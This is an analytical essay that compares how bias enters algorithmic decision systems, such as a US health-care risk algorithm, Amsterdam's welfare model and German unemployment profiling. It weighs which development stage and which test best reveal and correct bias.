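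UNESCO's questionnaire doesn't prevent a team from choosing its bias measures after seeing the results. UNESCO says teams should fill it in gradually and revisit it. That is sensible for recording new risks, but it also lets a team revise its stopping rule when the tool fails. The EU's AI Act is stricter because it requires developers of high-risk systems to define their measures and thresholds beforehand, and its planned standard on bias may narrow their choices further.

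Affected people have little protection against a project team's convenient choice. UNESCO wants their involvement to be an "integral and transformative" part of decision-making, but its template lets the project team state how much influence those people will have. Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop its welfare model before the first test, but the city went ahead. The city could have filled in UNESCO's template the same way whether or not it followed that advice.

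I think testers should still be free to choose a measure and a tolerance, but they should have to choose both before anyone sees a result. Medical researchers already register a trial's main outcome before the trial starts, so that readers can see whether they changed it. A city could likewise publish its test plan or file it with its auditor in advance. It could still amend the plan for a good reason, but it would have to explain the change to the people whose applications the tool will sort.

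## The stages of development at which bias enters, compared across the cases

By the time a city or hospital writes a test plan, someone has usually decided what the system will predict, gathered the data and built the model, and any of those steps could have introduced bias. Bias can start at one stage, become visible at another and be easiest to correct at a third, so asking which stage is most prone to bias combines three questions. In Amsterdam, for example, the welfare model's bias may have started with caseworkers' judgements about past applicants. It became visible in the trial without consequences, and the city tried to correct it by reweighting the training data.

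### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores. It referred the rest of the top 45% to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

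The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict total medical costs in the next, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A replay test comparing predicted with actual costs would have shown almost no bias. A paired test that changed only the patient's race would have shown none, because race wasn't an input.

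The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with how ill patients were. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because Black patients faced more barriers to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

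To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A real model would probably not achieve that increase. The simulation used illnesses from the year the software was trying to predict, and it never moved a sick White patient up from below the cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three models of their own, which give a better idea of what a developer could do. The models differed only in what they predicted, and the table shows the patients each placed in the top 3%:

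| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined illness and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, with the rest of the method unchanged.

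*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) used a partly synthetic version of the hospital's data to compare how much the choice of target and the choice of model affect decisions. Combining the three targets in different proportions could change the decision for nearly 5% of patients, while replacing the best model of a single target with one almost as accurate could change it for only 1–2%. This is good evidence that the target can matter more than the details of the model, but it comes from one dataset and simple linear models. The comparison also didn't measure the gap between groups, only how many decisions changed.

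Bias from a target is sometimes hard to explain. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that organisations may measure a target less accurately for some groups, or find it harder to predict for them. Another target might also serve an employer's business just as well and cause less disparity, but the employer would discover this only by trying both.

### Audits that start after the goal is fixed

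Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, draw a broader lesson from the health algorithm. If an audit begins after an institution has chosen a system's goal, the auditor can measure every error rate correctly and still approve an unfair policy. They call this risk "bias laundering" because a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and then gains the authority of an audit. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision, and they want affected people to influence the goal before launch.

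New York's hiring audits can fairly be criticized for comparing selection rates without examining what a tool's score predicts. In a sandbox, however, testers can try goals other than the original one. They can train a model for each plausible goal, run all the models on the same stored cases and compare whom each selects. If the manufacturer of the health care tool had done this before launch, it could have seen how predicting cost would affect Black patients.

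The 2019 study audited software whose goal was already fixed. The researchers could tell that the goal was wrong because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs. A sensible rule for any replay test is to score the system against at least one outcome that it wasn't trained to predict.

That won't fully answer Ragnedda and Ruiu. Testers can compare only goals that someone has proposed and that they can measure from the records. Even a count of chronic conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so it may understate illness among people with poor access to care. A hospital also can't use the results to decide whether to help the sickest patients or those whose costs it could reduce most. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities, and comparing targets would not have settled that objection either.

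### Who is in the training data

Many researchers treat training data as the main source of bias. *AIM* (2024), a method for finding and removing unfair training examples, assumes that models inherit their bias from the data. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* argues that design choices can create bias even with perfect data.

Whether the claim is true depends partly on what "data" means. If "data" includes the costs that the health algorithm learned to predict, its bias came from the data. But that definition would make almost any bias a data bias, so it wouldn't help a developer find the bias. If "data" means which people the records cover and how well, the health algorithm is a counterexample, because it learned to predict costs about equally well for both groups.

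Poor coverage of some groups in the training data does cause bias in other systems. *Mapping Algorithmic Bias in AI-Powered Electrocardiogram Interpretation Across the AI Life Cycle* (Lawal, Paton and colleagues, 2026) cites heart tools trained mostly on White men that were worse at detecting heart attacks in women and people of African descent. A replay test can reveal this bias if the test data include enough people from those groups. Collecting more training data from them is an obvious correction.

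Using newer data may do less to reduce bias. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, predicted which newly unemployed people in Germany would be out of work for more than a year, so that an employment office could offer them help. They trained one set of models on records from 2010 to 2015 and another on 2015 alone, thinking that models trained on the shorter period might learn less old discrimination. On 2016 data, the gap between the shares of Germans and non-Germans who would get help differed by at most 4 percentage points between the two sets. One year of records from the same labour market probably contains much the same inequalities as six, so this doesn't show that data are unimportant.

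### Labels that hide their own errors

A label is the recorded answer a model learns from. Labels can be wrong even when developers choose the right target. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted depression after childbirth from US insurance records. White women had higher recorded rates of depression than Black women, but population surveys suggested that this might be because clinics were slower to detect it in Black women.

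Suppose 1,000 White women and 1,000 Black women include 150 with depression in each group, and clinics record 120 of the White women's cases but only 75 of the Black women's. A model that reproduces the records perfectly would have no errors in a replay test, but it would miss 20% of depressed White women and 50% of depressed Black women. Only information from outside the records, such as the surveys, could reveal the difference.

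Common fairness corrections may not help when training labels are biased. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) cites work by Blum and Stangl showing that equalising flagging rates or error rates can fail to remove the bias and can worsen performance for most groups. The paper proposes tracing a model's mistakes back to the training examples that influenced them most, so that people can check those labels. It tests this on handwritten digits and chest X-rays with some labels deliberately changed. Real bias could be harder to find, because if clinics consistently overlook depression in one group, the model's predictions will agree with the wrong labels and won't look like mistakes.

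Getting new labels for a sample is slower but more reliable. Amsterdam did this when experts reinvestigated the applications its model had flagged.

### Building the model

A model can also treat groups unequally when its data and labels are sound. Training usually minimises the average error, which gives developers little reason to improve results for a small group. If a minority makes up 5% of cases, reducing its error rate by 10 percentage points lowers the average error rate by only half a point, the same as reducing everyone else's error rate by about half a point.

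Developers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites experiments in which compression reduced accuracy most for the classes with the fewest examples. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes the same problem for uncommon characteristics related to age and gender. A developer who compresses a model after testing it should therefore repeat the bias test, which is easy to do with a replay.

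Applying one formula to groups that differ can also cause bias. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning et al., 2025) gives the example of MELD, a score used to rank patients for liver transplants. MELD relies on creatinine, a substance in the blood that indicates how well the kidneys work. Women usually have less creatinine than men, so using the same formula for both sexes underestimates kidney problems in women and makes them less likely to get a transplant.

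### Running every combination of choices

Most studies change one design choice at a time. A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, runs every combination of a set of reasonable choices. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, used it on models that predict whether Americans with low incomes have public health insurance. They ran 61,440 combinations of nine decisions, including the type of model, the cut-off and whether to drop small racial groups from the training data.

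Each model's score was the largest difference between any two racial groups in true positive rates or false positive rates. A score of 0 means no gap and 1 means the largest possible gap. The scores covered this whole range, and models with similar overall performance often had very different gaps.

| Decision | Share of the variation in fairness it explains |
|---|---|
| How to split the data into training and test sets | 37.5% |
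| The split and the cut-off in combination | 31.3% |
| Cut-off | 8.1% |
| Any other single decision or combination | Less than 1% each |

This is weak evidence for ranking the stages. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a handful of people could determine the largest gap. Each way of splitting the data probably also put different members of the smallest groups in the test set, so much of the 37.5% may reflect who happened to be in it. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with five random seeds, but that doesn't rule this out, because each repeat would still have compared different test sets. They also never varied the target.

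Simson and colleagues then kept each model the same and changed only how they evaluated it. For example, they compared either White people with everyone else or every racial group separately, using either the whole test set or only Los Angeles. Across 28 such evaluations, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart for 94.5% of the models. Tiny groups probably explain much of this too. Even so, a developer could make a biased model look fair by choosing a convenient evaluation, without changing how the model treats anyone.

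### Who gets selected from the same scores

Kern and colleagues also tried different rules for using their unemployment scores, and the choice of rule reversed the gap between Germans and non-Germans without any change to the data or the model. If the office helped the 10% of people at highest risk, the most accurate model selected non-Germans 6 percentage points less often than Germans. If it helped the middle half of the risk ranking, as Austria's employment service reportedly did, the model selected non-Germans 23 points more often. Under either rule, the favoured group was at least roughly one and a half times as likely to get help as the other group.

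Moving an ordinary threshold can also change which measure shows a problem. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports experiments in which a higher threshold brought the gap in false positive rates close to zero but widened the gap in false negative rates. The first gap shrinks partly because a model that flags almost nobody has a false positive rate near zero in every group. Test results at one threshold may therefore be a poor guide to bias at another.

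Correcting bias earlier in development can make the choice of threshold matter less. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) found that reweighting a standard income dataset kept most gaps between groups smaller across a range of thresholds, with little loss of accuracy. Amsterdam's pilot is a reason for caution, because it revealed bias in a reweighted model that had looked fair on old applications.

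### What people do with the output

The health study is one of the few to measure whether staff corrected a system's bias. Doctors could look at patients' records before deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the P value was 0.83, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

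Adding a human reviewer is therefore not a dependable correction, as the hiring experiment in which people often followed a biased AI also suggests.

### Reviews of medical AI

Liu, Ning and colleagues reviewed 467 studies of fairness in medical AI. All used retrospective data, so they provided little evidence about bias that arises when staff use a tool on new patients. Two-thirds used only public datasets. Many studies found differences between groups, but the causes mostly remained unclear.

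Lawal and colleagues planned a review that would assign biases in AI for electrocardiograms to five stages, from data to after deployment. They identified 38 suitable studies. In their protocol, they acknowledge that it is still unclear at which stages bias arises.

The number of papers on each stage probably reflects what researchers can access at least as much as where bias starts, so counting papers wouldn't answer the question. Researchers can easily download a dataset and retrain a model, but they rarely get to watch a company choose its goal. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found only 13 papers on bias from human decisions in areas such as requirements and design, which is where the health algorithm went wrong.

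### The cases side by side

| Case | Stage at which bias entered | Test that showed it | Test that missed it | Correction tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health algorithm | Choice of what to predict | Replay scored against illness | Replay scored against cost | Target combining illness and cost | Excess illness at the same score fell by 84% |
| Amsterdam's original model | Unclear, possibly labels | Trial on past applications with new verdicts | None reported | Reweighting | Gap by nationality nearly closed on old cases, but widened for parents |
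| Amsterdam's corrected model | Unclear; new applicants or chance could explain the gap | Live pilot | Replay on old applications | None | City abandoned the model |
| Language models scoring CVs | Unclear, possibly post-training | Paired test with a company's details | Paired test with a simple prompt | Editing the models' activations | Average race gaps close to zero |
| P-WIN, the intensive care tool | Unclear; less data on Black patients or chance could explain the gap | Silent trial suggested a gap | Significance test with few events | None | Unresolved |
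| Cardiac arrest model | Data and model building | Replay on more than 10,000 records | None reported | New model using blood tests and clinical guidelines | No published results by sex |
| Simulated lenders | Use, as decisions changed later applications | Simulation over many rounds | Test of the first round | Different lending objectives | Simulators disagree about which is fairest |

The source of the bias is clearest in the health algorithm, because researchers could change the target and keep everything else the same. It is also clear in the lending simulations, but there the researchers wrote the feedback into the code. In most of the other cases, testers found a gap without establishing where it began.

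Several of the tests that missed a bias relied on something the developers had already used or assumed, such as the health algorithm's costs or Amsterdam's old applications. Testers found more when they added new information, such as diagnoses, fresh verdicts or a realistic employer's prompt. But the most realistic test was not always the best. A replay was enough to expose the health algorithm's bias, while P-WIN's silent trial on live patients had too few events to show whether the gap was real.

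Correcting the health algorithm by changing its target addressed the cause of its bias, whereas editing the language models' activations worked even though nobody had established what caused the race gap.

### Which stage to check first

Sasseville and colleagues found that the most promising corrections in primary care came before training, through changes to labels or weights. In one heart disease model, later attempts to recalibrate the scores by group or equalise error rates widened the differences in errors. But their review covered only 17 studies of different conditions and groups, and the heart disease model was its only example of later correction, so it can't show that early corrections generally work better.

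The fixes can't be ranked simply by effort either. Moving a threshold takes minutes, but it usually exchanges one kind of error for another. Relabelling may need months of expert work. Changing a target can be fairly easy if the records already contain a better outcome, as they did for the health algorithm, but very hard if someone has to start collecting that data.

The evidence does not support a general ranking of stages by how much bias they cause. A better comparison would vary the target, data, labels, model, threshold and staff decisions within one system, and judge every version against the same outcome. Even then, the ranking would depend on which options researchers chose for each stage. If they compared two very different targets but two similar thresholds, the target would seem more important.

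A developer with limited time should probably still check the target first, because scoring stored cases against a second outcome is often quick. In the hospital's data, choosing cost instead of illness as the target nearly halved the share of Black patients selected, and a bias test based on cost would have missed this drop.
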